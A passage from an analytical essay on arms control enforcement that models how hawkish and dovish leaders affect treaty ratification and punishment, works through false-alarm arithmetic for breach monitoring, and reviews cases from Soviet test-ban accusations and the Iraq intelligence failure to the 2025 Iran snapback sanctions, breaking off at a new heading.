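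*The Ratification Premium* (Kreps, Saunders and Schultz 2018) reports that soon after Congress approved the agreements, the administration replaced officials at the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, partly to placate the hawks. Under President Carter, Jackson's protégé, Lieutenant General Edward Rowny, represented the Joint Chiefs of Staff on the SALT II delegation. Carter's administration hoped his presence would help win Jackson over.

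The treaty that Carter signed in June 1979 met the main demand of Jackson and the other hawks by setting the same overall limit on each side's missiles and bombers. They still opposed it. Rowny resigned on the eve of the signing, and Jackson compared the treaty to the appeasement of Hitler at Munich. In December Jackson wrote a Senate committee report condemning it. Rowny's place on the delegation probably made his opposition more damaging, because he could claim inside knowledge of the negotiations.

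Rowny's role did not make punishment more likely either. A negotiator's work ends when the treaty is signed, and he had no authority over what would happen after a breach.

### Why senators trust a hawk's treaty

Kreps and colleagues offer an explanation for why hawks find it easier to get treaties approved. In their model, a state spends a share m of its resources on arms and its rival spends a share n. Each politician in the first state values the result at

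(1 − m) + g × m / (m + n).

The first part is what remains for other purposes, and the second is the benefit of military strength relative to the rival. A higher g means a more hawkish politician.

Suppose both states spend 25% on arms and are considering a treaty that would cut this to 15%. If the rival cheats, it keeps spending 25%. The table applies the formula to two possible presidents.

| President | No treaty | Treaty, rival complies | Treaty, rival cheats |
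| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More hawkish, g = 1 | 1.25 | 1.35 | 1.225 |
| Dovish, g = 0.64 | 1.07 | 1.17 | 1.09 |

A hawkish president's signature reassures senators who know less than he does, because he would sign only if he expected the rival to comply. Senators can't tell from a dovish president's signature whether the treaty is safe, since he wants to spend less on arms anyway and would sign even if he expected the rival to cheat.

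A dove can solve this problem by winning the support of a hawkish senator who knows the subject. The senator may demand a concession in return, which Kreps and colleagues call the ratification premium. It is usually more spending on weapons that the treaty doesn't cover. His support still reassures the other senators, because he would demand much more to endorse an unsafe treaty.

One paper compared two pairs of treaties. Nixon's anti-missile treaty and interim agreement each passed the Senate by 88 votes to 2. Nixon promised to fund a new submarine and bomber, both of which he already wanted. Carter needed Senator Sam Nunn's support to ratify the SALT II treaty, and Nunn asked him to raise defence spending by 4 to 5% instead of the planned 3%. Carter announced an increase of about 4% on 12 December 1979, but the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan later that month and he gave up on ratification.

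In the second pair, George W. Bush's 2002 treaty with Russia passed 95 to 0, although it added no new inspections. Obama's New START was similar in many respects but had its own inspection system. Obama promised about $85 billion over ten years to modernise the nuclear arsenal, and the treaty passed 71 to 26, though Jon Kyl, the senator he had courted most, still opposed it.

The wider record is less clear. Kreps and colleagues list 15 major arms control agreements with Moscow since 1945. The Senate eventually approved all nine signed by Republican presidents and four of the six signed by Democrats. The difference isn't statistically significant. Party loyalty could also explain it, since Democrats tend to support arms control whoever signs the treaty, while Republicans have more reason to deny a Democratic president a success. In the model, a senator's party bias has the same effect as a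 more hawkish outlook, so votes alone can't distinguish the two.

Survey experiments can better isolate the effect of a president's reputation, because researchers can vary it while holding the policy constant. In *Hawks, Doves, and Peace* (2019), Michaela Mattes and Jessica Weeks found that Americans were more supportive of an overture to a rival when a hawkish president made it. Respondents had more confidence in his judgement, and many saw him as a moderate. He kept his advantage even when the overture failed.

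If voters forgive a hawk more readily when cooperation fails, as that last result suggests, he may also find it politically easier to overlook a breach, which could make him less likely to enforce a treaty. The experiments didn't test this, and most voters may not follow treaties closely. In a poll shortly before the New START vote, 83% of Americans had heard little or nothing about the treaty.

Hawks' advantage in making peace probably also depends on elections. Goldfien (2025), in *To Agree or Not to Agree*, argues that an autocrat has less need to persuade the public, and that the elites who can remove him often know as much about foreign affairs as he does. Goldfien therefore expects doves to be better placed to make peace in autocracies. His examples are Mikhail Gorbachev, who ended the Cold War with Reagan, and Anwar Sadat, who made peace between Egypt and Israel with the hawkish Menachem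 Begin. Both cases ended in agreement, so they can't show how often other pairings of leaders fail to reach one.

Foreign governments may also trust a hawk less than his own voters do. Mattes and Weeks (2022) argue in *Reacting to the Olive Branch* that a hawk's conciliatory gesture may have disadvantages abroad that partly offset his advantage at home.

### Does cooperation begun by a hawk last longer?

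*The Politics of Risking Peace* (Schultz 2005) links a hawk's popularity to what happens after an agreement. In its model, two states that don't at first know what the other wants spend two periods learning whether they can cooperate. In one state, voters are also unsure about their own leader. They judge him by whether he cooperated, then decide whether to keep him.

A hawk who cooperates moves towards the political centre, which gives moderate voters a reason to re-elect him, whereas a dove who cooperates may only confirm voters' suspicion that he would cooperate with anyone. Cooperation is therefore more likely to continue when a moderate hawk begins it.

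The opposition's views can strengthen this effect. Suppose incumbents win half of all elections and continue any cooperation they began. If a hawk loses, the dovish successor also continues it, but if a dove loses, the hawkish successor ends it half the time. Cooperation begun by a hawk then always survives the election, while cooperation begun by a dove survives 75% of the time.

Cooperation can last because neither domestic political party wants to end it, even while the rival country is cheating. Schultz's model helps explain why a country might keep its own side of an agreement, but it gives less reason to think that fear of punishment will make the other side comply.

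### Would the rival fear a hawk more?

The arms spending example suggests that hardliners might make agreements easier to enforce. Suppose the rival also has g = 1. It gets 1.35 if both sides comply, 1.375 if it cheats and the other side keeps disarming, and only 1.25 if it cheats and the other side returns to its old spending.

A hawkish president who discovers the rival's breach gets a payoff of 1.225 if he stays in the treaty and 1.25 if he rearms, so he rearms. A dovish president gets 1.09 by staying and 1.07 by rearming, so he stays. The rival therefore gains by cheating on a dove but loses by cheating on a hawk who finds out and reacts quickly. The preferences that make senators trust a hawk's treaty also make his threat to rearm more believable.

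Kreps and colleagues don't test whether hardliners make agreements easier to enforce, because their cases stop at ratification. Reagan's record is mixed. He had campaigned against SALT II, but as president he kept to the unratified treaty's limits. In early 1984 his administration publicly accused the Soviet Union of breaching them, yet the United States didn't exceed them until November 1986. Supporters of the limits argued that without them the Soviet Union could expand its forces faster than the United States. Even a hawk may hesitate to punish a breach by abandoning limits if doing so would free the violator to build more.

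### Punishing Iran for complying

The opposite danger is that a hawk will punish a state that has kept its word. In the 2015 deal, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. Congress passed a law that year requiring the president to certify every 90 days that Iran was carrying out the deal. If he didn't, Congress could use a faster procedure to restore sanctions.

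The law required the president to certify Iran's compliance, and also that the sanctions relief was proportionate to what Iran had done and vital to American security. He could therefore refuse certification without finding a breach.

Trump certified the Iran nuclear deal twice in 2017 but refused to do so again on 13 October. Iran had slightly exceeded a limit on heavy water twice in 2016 and corrected it both times. International inspectors were reporting that it was complying. The administration argued that the sanctions relief was out of proportion to Iran's concessions. Congress did not restore the sanctions. On 8 May 2018 Trump left the deal and restored the sanctions himself, while inspectors were still reporting compliance.

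Trump promised to negotiate a more comprehensive agreement with Iran. He threatened to leave the existing agreement in order to get better terms, not to enforce the ones it had, and this weakened Iran's reason to comply. Iran stayed within the main limits for about a year, then began exceeding them in July 2019. By the time he left office in January 2021, there was no replacement agreement.

In the earlier treaty example, a rival will cheat if it expects more than a one-third chance of being punished despite complying, even if punishment after a breach is certain.

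The withdrawal may also have helped Iran's own hardliners. Melnick and Smith (2022), in *International Negotiations in the Shadow of Elections*, note that Iranians elected Ebrahim Raisi president in 2021 after he demanded more sanctions relief. But Iran's Guardian Council had barred most of his prominent rivals from running, so the result is weak evidence of what Iranian voters wanted.

### When voters replace the enforcer

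A democratic leader who promises to enforce a treaty may lose the next election. *Reelection and Renegotiation* (Buisseret and Bernhardt 2018) models a foreign government that makes concessions in return for a country's cooperation. The two governments can agree on terms before that country's election, and those terms remain in force afterwards unless one side renegotiates them or the new government withdraws.

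A government that dislikes the agreement can threaten more convincingly to leave it, so voters may elect a hawkish government when they think the foreign government could concede much more. Once they have good terms, voters may prefer a friendlier government that will preserve the agreement, so a hawk who negotiates good terms can lose office as a result.

A hawkish leader's successor may value an agreement too much to punish a breach. A rival might therefore sign under pressure from the hawk and expect to deal with a more forgiving government later.

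Buisseret and Bernhardt also find that a hostile government will sign a mutually beneficial agreement only if the next election is far enough away. A friendly government, by contrast, may sign an agreement whose immediate costs exceed its benefits when an election is near, because the foreign government will offer generous terms to help it stay in power. A more hostile opposition can reduce those concessions, contrary to the Schelling conjecture, because the foreign government has less need to help the incumbent if the opposition is too extreme to win.

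Melnick and Smith show how a hawk can gain from signing a worse deal. In their example, a country can concede one-third or two-thirds of what a foreign power wants. A dovish leader would accept either deal. A hawkish leader who inherited the one-third deal would keep it, but she would leave the two-thirds deal.

That willingness to leave becomes valuable after an election if the country has already signed the two-thirds deal. A hawk can then threaten to abandon the deal and renegotiate the concession down to zero. A dove would have to keep making the concession, because nobody would believe his threat to leave. Voters who look ahead therefore have a reason to choose the hawk. With Melnick and Smith's weights, the hawk is about 44 percentage points more likely to win if the country signs the two-thirds deal than if it signs the one-third deal.

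The effect disappears if voters ignore the agreement, as many Americans may have done with New START. It also changes if voters judge leaders only on past results. But when the effect occurs, a hawk can win votes by threatening to abandon a deal that the other side has kept.

The foreign power has to consider this when deciding whether to comply. If it expects a 40% chance that the next government will punish it whatever it does, that is above the one-third limit in the treaty example, so it would break the treaty even if the present leader were certain to punish every breach.

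## How often would a binding response punish a state that kept its word?

A rival that keeps a treaty may still be punished because of an election, as in the last example, or because a monitor made a mistake. Suppose a state breaches a treaty in 2% of years, and a monitor raises an alarm in 90% of the years with a breach and 5% of the years without one. Over 1,000 years there would be 20 breaches, and the monitor would catch 18. In the other 980 years it would raise 49 false alarms. Only 18 of its 67 alarms, or 27%, would be real. If every alarm triggered punishment automatically, nearly three in four punishments would fall on a state that had kept the treaty.

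If a second source with the same error rates checks every alarm, it will confirm about 16 of the 18 breaches and repeat only two or three of the 49 false alarms. When both sources raise an alarm, the chance of a breach is therefore 87%. But this holds only if the two sources err independently. Two agencies that rely on the same informant will make the same mistakes, so the second alarm adds very little.

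A state that complies for ten years has a 40% chance of facing at least one false alarm. If two states monitor each other and both comply, the chance of at least one false alarm between them over the same period is 64%.

These figures depend on how often breaches happen, which nobody knows. An official who believes the rival cheats in 20% of years would take the first alarm to mean an 82% chance of a breach. A colleague who believes the rate is 2% could disagree completely with her about what to do, even though both have read the alarm correctly.

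### How sure should a judge be?

Let D be the cost of punishing an innocent state and B the cost of sparing a guilty one. If the probability of a breach is b, punishing costs (1 − b)D on average and sparing costs bB. Punishing is the better choice when bB is greater than (1 − b)D, which means

b > D / (D + B).

A leader who thinks the two errors are equally bad (D = B) acts only when a breach is more likely than not. He ignores the first alarm and acts on the second. A hawk who thinks sparing the guilty is four times as bad as punishing the innocent (B = 4D) acts once the probability of a breach exceeds 20%, which it does after the first alarm. Compared with the first leader, she would punish fewer than two additional breaches over the 1,000 years and would wrongly punish the rival about 47 more times.

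A hawk who can resist the violator's offers is likely to be this quick to act. In the treaty example, an official who gains h from punishing a real breach loses h − 2 by sparing a guilty state and 3 by punishing an innocent one. She therefore punishes when the probability of guilt is above 3 / (h + 1). The violator cannot buy her off if h is more than 8, which puts this threshold below one-third.

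A high override cost discriminates even less between guilty and innocent states. In the same example, the leader loses 3 by punishing, whether or not there was a breach. If he holds back, he loses the override cost, plus 1 if the breach was real. With an override cost of 2.5, he punishes only if the probability of a breach is at least 50%. With an override cost of 3 or more, he punishes however weak the evidence is, and it took an override cost above 6 to stop a hard-bargaining violator from buying its way out. At that level, the standard of proof depends entirely on whoever decides whether there was a breach.

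### Where to set the trigger

Many monitors produce a measurement, and someone has to decide which readings count as a breach. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. The United States estimated the size of Soviet tests from seismic waves. Officials usually described the method as accurate to within a factor of two, meaning that 95% of readings from a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons.

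If the United States had treated every reading above 150 kilotons as a breach, it would have wrongly accused the Soviet Union after half of all tests held exactly at that limit. Waiting for a reading above 300 kilotons would have cut false accusations to 1 in 40 of those tests, but would have missed half of all 300-kiloton tests. Better instruments reduce both errors. If the method were accurate to within a factor of 1.3, a threshold of 195 kilotons would still lead to false accusations after 1 in 40 tests at the limit, but it would miss fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the 300-kiloton tests.

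The more often a state tests above the limit, the more likely it is to be caught. *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, calculated that three 300-kiloton tests would all read at or below the 150-kiloton limit only about once in 64,000 times. But repeated testing also works against an honest state that tests at the limit, because some of its readings are bound to come out too high.

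In *Treaty Verification with an Uncertain Partner*, Weissenberger (1991) worked out where an inspector should set the trigger. Beyond some point, lowering the trigger weakens deterrence because it mostly adds punishment of a rival that has complied. The inspector does best with a trigger just strict enough to deter, but a small error there can make deterrence collapse, so he has reason to leave a margin. Once the rival complies, the inspector would prefer not to challenge it at all. Weissenberger assumes the inspector keeps to his original rule, but in practice he might have to delegate the decision to make that believable.

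The size of the response also matters. Downs, Rocke and Siverson, in *Arms Races and Cooperation*, list imperfect intelligence and problems of interpretation among the obstacles to slowing an arms race. A state that matches every arms increase it thinks it sees will sometimes match an imaginary one, and its rival will then see a real increase and respond. George Downs and David Rocke's *Optimal Imperfection?* (1995), which deals mainly with trade treaties, argues that treaties often do better with moderate penalties because governments will sometimes break the rules under unforeseen domestic pressure. The risk of punishing a state by mistake is a similar reason for moderation.

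*Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation* points out that enforcement is meant to prevent breaches, so a government should want the mildest response that still deters them. In the treaty example, where the violator gains 4, a penalty imposed after the first alarm has to make it lose at least 4.7. If the penalty follows only a second alarm, the loss has to be almost 5. This slightly larger penalty maintains deterrence despite the stricter standard of proof, while the average loss to a state that complies falls from about 0.24 a year to 0.01. However, a short response window may not leave time to wait for a second alarm.

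### Four accusations

In the following cases the United States made an accusation that proved wrong or that it could not support.

| Accusation | Who pressed it | What corrected it | Time taken |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Soviet nuclear tests exceeded 150 kilotons | The Reagan administration | Better seismology | About nine years |
| A Chinese ship was taking chemical weapon ingredients to Iran | The Clinton White House | A search of the cargo | About six weeks |
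| North Korea was hiding a nuclear site in tunnels | Intelligence officials and members of Congress | A visit to the site | About nine months |
| Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme | The George W. Bush administration | Searches after the invasion | About two years |

In the Soviet case, many alarms relied on the same flawed formula for estimating a test's yield from its seismic waves. American seismologists had based the formula mostly on tests in Nevada, where hot rock deep underground absorbs much of the seismic energy. The cold, solid rock under the Soviet site in Kazakhstan transmits that energy strongly, so Soviet tests looked larger than they were. This effect was publicly known. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine 1993) describes a 1965 American test in Alaska that had a yield of 80 kilotons but was estimated at 300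 using the Nevada formula.

In 1977 a scientific panel advising the Air Force agreed that the estimates needed correcting, but it recommended only about half the correction that the data suggested because it wanted to be sure not to underestimate a Soviet test. Some estimates therefore stayed above the 150-kiloton limit, and from 1981 to 1990 the executive branch repeatedly accused Moscow of "likely" violations. The Office of Technology Assessment found that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests had central estimates above the limit, and that about as many American tests did when measured the same way. Both sets of results were consistent with compliance.

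People disagreed about whether this was an honest mistake. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* argued that the Soviet Union was cheating and that the Carter administration had adopted the correction to avoid a confrontation. An article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, *Lies that stopped a test ban*, claimed that the accusations were known to be false when first made. Van der Vink and Paine blamed a conflict of interest, since the institutions that judged whether test limits could be verified opposed further limits. Van der Vink and Paine weren't neutral either, as van der Vink had directed the congressional study and Paine worked for an environmental group that had set up its own monitoring stations in the Soviet Union.

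An American test in 1988 supports their view of the measurements. Soviet scientists watched the test, and the on-site method that Washington preferred measured its yield at 155 to 163 kilotons. The State Department insisted that the test was within the limit.

In February 1990 the Bush administration softened the charge but didn't withdraw it, writing that "past evidence suggested" that some tests had exceeded the threshold. Ratifying the treaty would have brought an exchange of test data that could have settled the matter much earlier, but senators were unwilling to ratify it, partly because they doubted the measurements. If a law had attached penalties to a finding of "likely" violation, the United States could have punished the Soviet Union for most of a decade.

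The Chinese case was much shorter because the accusation was specific and easy to check. In late July 1993 American intelligence reported that the container ship *Yinhe* was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. In an oral history included in van Heijst's *Spy vs Spy* (2018), an American diplomat recalls that officials thought the intelligence was "solid gold" and that the national security adviser, Tony Lake, insisted on acting. American ships and aircraft tracked the *Yinhe* around the Persian Gulf until Saudi officials led a search in the port of Dammam. The search of about 600 containers found no evidence of the chemicals, according to the Los Angeles Times article *No Chemicals on Chinese Vessel, State Dept. Says*.

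The intelligence may have had some basis. Hua Di, a former engineer in China's missile programme, told the Stanford University News Service that the chemicals had been on the original loading list but that Chinese customs had stopped the export. He was relying on sources in China, and his account is hard to confirm. If he was right, the United States detected a real plan but accused China after Beijing had stopped it. The South China Morning Post's *Legal action threat over Yinhe search* reports that China demanded a public apology, which Washington refused, and that the shipping line claimed $12.93 million in damages.

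Congress responded to the accusation against North Korea by restricting money for the country's fuel oil. Under the Agreed Framework of 1994, North Korea froze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and two power reactors. In August 1998 the American press reported that intelligence agencies suspected a secret nuclear site in tunnels at Kumchang-ni, and within weeks a senator said that North Korea had already broken the agreement. Congress provided $35 million for the oil, but the Arms Control Association reports that Congress withheld the money until the end of March 1999 and would then release it only if the president certified that North Korea had no nuclear activities outside the agreement.

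The deadline gave both governments a reason to settle the question. On 16 March North Korea agreed to admit American inspectors. It had first demanded $300 million, but accepted help growing potatoes while the United States continued its food aid. A team of 14 visited in May and found an extensive, empty tunnel complex. In June the State Department concluded that the site did not, "at present", violate the agreement, according to the Acronym Institute (1999). The wording was careful because North Korea had two months' notice of the visit, and inspectors couldn't tell from an empty tunnel what it was built for. A second team found the complex unchanged a year later.

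This was the best result of the four. The certification rule contained no accusation against North Korea, and it left time for a visit before the money ran out. A law that cut off the oil as soon as the suspicion arose might have ended the agreement, even though the tunnel was empty.

### What the Iraq inquiries found

In October 2002 American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003. By October 2004 American search teams had concluded that the stockpiles did not exist, although Iraq had breached some of its obligations, including a limit on the range of its missiles.

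According to the Arms Control Association, a commission that Bush appointed in 2004, led by the judge Laurence Silberman and former senator Charles Robb, said the agencies were "dead wrong" in almost all of their pre-war judgments. The commission also found no evidence that political pressure had influenced the assessments. AlterNet's *We Told You So* (2005) quotes the commission's statement that the analysts "universally agreed" that pressure had never caused them to alter a judgment, but rejects the commission's conclusion.

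That finding is narrower than it seems. Silberman said the commission had no authority to consider how policymakers had used the intelligence, according to The Vindicator's *U.S. was 'dead wrong'*. In July 2004, the Senate Intelligence Committee had also reported no political pressure. The Carnegie Endowment objected that the content of the intelligence reports had changed dramatically during 2002, before the war. A 2008 Senate report found that some public statements by senior officials went further than the intelligence supported. In Britain, the Chilcot inquiry concluded in 2016 that the government had presented its judgments with unjustified certainty.

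Analysts can also be wrong when nobody is pressuring them. The WMD Commission records the defence that it would have been hard to conclude that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction, because it had used them before and had deceived and obstructed inspectors. In the arithmetic above, analysts who already believe that breaches are common need only one weak alarm to feel almost certain. A clean inspection should then reduce their confidence. If an inspection would expose a real breach 80% of the time, finding nothing lowers a 27% probability of a breach to about 7%. An official who always suspects concealment, as Owen Sheaks did over Iraq in 2001, never lowers the estimate.

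Congress had authorised the use of force against Iraq, but no statute required the United States to invade, and Bush could have waited for the inspectors to finish. Leaders who want to punish can therefore act on a false alarm without a binding device. Such a device matters most when the leader has doubts and would otherwise hold back.

### Breaches that cautious judges miss

A judge who waits for a second alarm misses 19% of breaches in the example, compared with 10% for one who acts on the first. Some real breaches lasted for years while outsiders doubted them. In 1979, an anthrax outbreak killed dozens of people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. Washington suspected an accident at a germ weapons plant, which would have meant a breach of the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention. Moscow blamed tainted meat, and several Western scientists found that plausible. President Yeltsin admitted in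 1992 that the military was responsible.

Iraq ran an advanced nuclear weapons programme while it was a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty and under regular inspection, and inspectors discovered the programme only after the 1991 Gulf War. American analysts had missed it too, which probably made them readier to believe in another one in 2002.

North Korea was cheating too, though apparently not at Kumchang-ni. Sokolski (2000) notes that in February 2000, between the two visits to the tunnels, President Clinton told Congress of possible evidence that North Korea was pursuing a covert nuclear weapons programme. He did so because Congress had again made some of the fuel money depend on a certificate. In 2002 American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium, and in 2010 North Korea showed visiting American scientists a working enrichment plant. The inspectors were right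 about the tunnels, but their findings at one site were little evidence of what was happening in the rest of the country.

A hawk's low threshold can therefore be reasonable. If an undetected breach would give the rival a lasting military advantage, B may be four times D, and it makes sense to act at 20%. It makes much less sense for a treaty limit such as 150 kilotons, where one slightly larger test would change little.

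### The Chinese test of 2020

A more recent accusation remains unsettled. On 6 February 2026 Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno said China had secretly tested a nuclear device on 22 June 2020. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* calls this the first direct American charge that China had violated its obligations as a signatory of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. The treaty, which has not entered into force, bans all nuclear explosions. DiNanno said China had set off the device in a large underground chamber to muffle the seismic waves, a technique called decoupling.

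Later that month, according to the Vienna research centre VCDNP (2026), Assistant Secretary Christopher Yeaw cited a recording from the Makanchi seismic station in Kazakhstan. China denied the charge, and its Foreign Ministry (2026) pointed out that the head of the treaty's monitoring organisation had said its network detected no event consistent with a nuclear weapon test. According to Small Wars Journal's *Testing “On An Equal Basis” or a Three-Way Arms Control Agreement* (2026), the network did record two small seismic events that day, both far below the size at which it can confirm a test.

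If the network detects nothing, that is weak evidence that China didn't test, because the network would probably miss a muffled test. A faint signal is also weak evidence of a test unless experts can rule out a small earthquake or an industrial blast. In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment doubted that seismologists could confidently identify muffled explosions below one or two kilotons, though instruments and methods have improved since.

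The Trump administration also has an interest in the answer because, as Small Wars Journal notes, it can use the claim that China violated the nuclear testing moratorium to justify American testing. That is a reason to examine the evidence closely, as in the 1980s, but it doesn't make the charge false. *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026), from the Polish institute PISM, observes that the allegation fits earlier speculation by outside experts, although no other government or intelligence service had confirmed it by mid-February.

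The treaty allows on-site inspections only once it is in force, so inspectors could not examine the site soon after the event. According to PISM (2026), the dispute is now hard for either side to resolve because of the time that has passed and the lack of such inspections. A law that attached penalties to the American finding would have had no effect for more than five years, and would then have punished China on evidence that outsiders still can't check.

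## Can a response be automatic and still allow a mistake to be corrected?

A treaty can give an accused state time to answer a charge, but it also has to settle what happens if nobody acts. Ordinarily, the state goes unpunished until someone decides to punish it, but under snapback, suspended sanctions return unless a vote keeps them suspended.

A UN Security Council resolution needs nine of 15 votes and no veto from a permanent member, so Russia alone can ordinarily block sanctions on a friendly state. Under snapback, sanctions return unless the Council votes to continue relief, so Russia would have to find nine votes and persuade the United States, Britain and France not to veto. When the Council is divided, a state therefore escapes sanctions under the ordinary rule and faces them under snapback, whether or not it broke the treaty.

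### How the Iran deal's snapback worked

The 2015 nuclear deal had eight participants: Iran, the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, Germany and the European Union. A participant with a complaint first took it to a Joint Commission of all the participants, which had 15 days to settle it. Foreign ministers then had another 15 days. During that time, a three-member Advisory Board with one independent member could give an opinion. RUSI's *Explaining UN 'Snapback' in the Iran Deal* describes this opinion as non-binding. The Commission then had five days to consider the opinion. If the complaint was still unresolved, the complainant could stop meeting its own commitments, notify the Security Council, or do both.

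These stages could end within 35 days. But according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American research organisation, the participants could extend the talks indefinitely by consensus. Iran could not prolong them alone, because the complainant also had to agree.

After receiving notice, the Council had to vote within 30 days on a draft resolution to continue the sanctions relief. If no member proposed a draft, its president had to propose one. If the draft failed, the old sanctions applied again.

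The accuser only had to believe there had been "significant non-performance", and no one else had to confirm it. Britain or France could start the process and then veto the relief, so either could bring the sanctions back regardless of the evidence.

The deal also used a default to speed up trade. When the Joint Commission made a recommendation on a proposed sale of nuclear-related goods to Iran, the UN Security Council (2016) treated the recommendation as approved after five working days unless the Council voted to reject it.

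### Who can start an automatic response?

The United States tried to use snapback in August 2020, two years after leaving the deal. In a letter circulated by the United Nations (2020), the United States argued that the Council's resolution still gave it that right. Thirteen of the Council's 15 members disagreed, and the Council's president took no action.

Britain, France and Germany had begun their own complaint that January, after Iran exceeded the deal's limits. According to Iran Watch, a website that follows Iran's weapons programmes, the participants extended the talks indefinitely three weeks later. The Europeans did not notify the Council until 28 August 2025. By then Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, although the deal capped enrichment at 3.67%. Snapback had removed the Council's power to forgive Iran, but the accusing countries could still delay notifying the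 Council.

The delay probably ended because the right to use snapback was due to expire with the Council's resolution on 18 October 2025.

The Europeans offered to postpone the sanctions if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for its uranium and resumed talks with Washington. In early September Iran agreed with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) on a way to restart inspections, but the Europeans thought this was not enough. On 19 September a draft resolution to continue the sanctions relief failed, with four votes in favour, nine against and two abstentions. A Russian and Chinese proposal to allow six more months failed by the same vote on 26 September, and the sanctions returned the next day.

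Iran, Russia and China rejected the result. One objection, set out in a document circulated by the United Nations (2025), was that the process had to begin with the deal's complaint stages. The Europeans replied that they had used those stages in 2020. Russia and China also argue that all the sanctions ended for good on 18 October 2025, according to The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026).

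In both 2020 and 2025, governments argued about whether anyone had validly started the process. An automatic response avoids a vote on punishment, but the parties still have to accept that the process has begun.

### Did the restored sanctions change anything?

The sanctions cover arms, missiles, nuclear goods and some Iranian assets. The European Union and Britain restored them, and in June 2026 several Arab and Western states called on every country to apply them. But the Council's sanctions committee has had no chair, and Russia and China rejected eight candidates for the panel of experts meant to report on evasion. On 17 September 2026 the two countries vetoed an extension of the panel's mandate, although 11 members voted for it.

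The American ambassador to the UN said that Russia had sent Iran fighter aircraft and armoured vehicles in late 2025, according to JNS's *Waltz blasts Russia, China for killing Iran snapback sanctions panel*. If the claim is true, Russia is ignoring the arms embargo as well as disputing it. The United States plans to set up a monitoring panel outside the Security Council.

Iran has not become more open. In October 2026 the head of the IAEA told the Council that inspectors could work only at the Bushehr power plant (Anews, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access*, 2026). It is hard to blame snapback for this, or to think snapback could have prevented it, because the inspectors had left in June 2025, when Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites, and a second war began in February 2026.

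The threat of sanctions may have achieved more than the sanctions themselves, because Iran agreed to restart inspections before the sanctions took effect. It cancelled that agreement in November 2025.

Iran has since come under much heavier pressure from other sources. The National's *US Treasury says progress made in isolating Iran's economy* (2026) reports that Iran's crude exports fell to zero in September 2026 under an American naval blockade, and that a finance institute still doubted Iran would make concessions. The UN sanctions don't ban crude exports. Snapback changed Iran's legal position for the states that accept it, but there is little sign that it improved Iran's conduct.

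It also provides no automatic way to lift the sanctions. That takes a new Security Council resolution, which any permanent member can veto. When the United States and Iran signed a memorandum in June 2026, Arab News' *UN sanctions loom over US-Iran peace deal* (2026) pointed out that economic relief would depend on a divided Council. Iran's enrichment was not in doubt, but if the accusation had been false, Iran would have needed its accusers' consent to get the sanctions lifted.

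### Separating the judge from the punisher

One safeguard is to let a body with no stake in the punishment decide whether a breach occurred. Snapback lacked this safeguard, because the punishment was automatic and the accuser decided whether there had been a breach. Separately, the IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance and referred it to the Council in September 2026, but new sanctions would have needed an ordinary vote, which Russia and China could veto.

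The more real breaches a separate judge misses, the weaker deterrence becomes. In the treaty example, if monitors detect 90% of breaches, the judge has to confirm about three-quarters of those to keep the probability of punishment above two-thirds. A cautious panel that confirms only 60% would lower the probability to 54%, which is too low to deter cheating.

### Time to explain

The United States and the Soviet Union created the Standing Consultative Commission in 1972 to discuss questions about their first arms control agreements. Their delegations met in Geneva at least twice a year and kept the proceedings private unless both sides agreed to publish them.

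In 1973 American intelligence noticed new silos at Soviet missile sites. If they were for missiles, they breached the SALT interim agreement. The Soviet delegation said the silos were launch control centres, and by 1977 further intelligence had convinced Washington. The Soviets also complained about covers over American silos. The Americans said the covers kept out the weather, and later made them smaller.

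The commission also dealt with a real breach. In 1976 the Soviet Union admitted that it was late in dismantling 41 old missile launchers. It promised to finish by June and to hold back new submarines until then, and it did both.

But the commission had no judge and no deadline. From 1983 the Americans complained there about the radar at Krasnoyarsk, but the Soviets insisted it was for tracking objects in space and admitted the breach only in 1989. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger thought the commission had become a way to bury Soviet violations.

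A fixed period would prevent such a long delay, but even a short delay makes cheating harder to deter. If two extra months of cheating raise the violator's gain from 4 to 5, the probability of punishment must be above five-sixths instead of two-thirds.

A chance to cure the breach can do more damage than the delay. If a violator can always escape punishment by stopping when caught, it gains 4 when nobody notices and loses nothing when somebody does, so it has an incentive to cheat. An innocent state should therefore be able to clear itself without losing anything, but a guilty one should have to give up what it gained and accept something more, such as extra inspections.

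### Reversible first steps

A mild first step limits the harm from a false alarm. For instance, the accuser could suspend a shipment of technology or begin preparing new weapons without deploying them. If this makes the accused lose 1 and the accuser 0.5, taking the first step by mistake does a sixth of the damage of the full punishment, which makes them lose 6 and 3.

Punishing in steps weakens credibility only a little if the heavier steps follow on a schedule. If each step needs a new decision, credibility falls a lot, because a leader who would rather forgive can stop after the first, and a loss of 1 won't deter a violator that gains 4.

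Someone must also be able to reverse a step in practice. The first measures should lapse on a fixed date unless a finding supports them. The restored sanctions on Iran do not lapse this way.

### A second source

Requiring a second, independent source reduces credibility only slightly when both sources are good. In the earlier example, 81% of breaches are detected by both sources, which is still enough to deter the violator. If each source detected only 75% of breaches, 56% would be detected by both, which is too few to deter the violator.

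A guilty state can also try to stop the second source from seeing anything. The treaty could let the accuser demand an inspection and count a refusal as confirmation of the breach. This would make obstruction less useful, but an innocent state might also refuse an inspection, either to protect unrelated military secrets or because its rival had recently bombed the site.

### What should a waiver cost?

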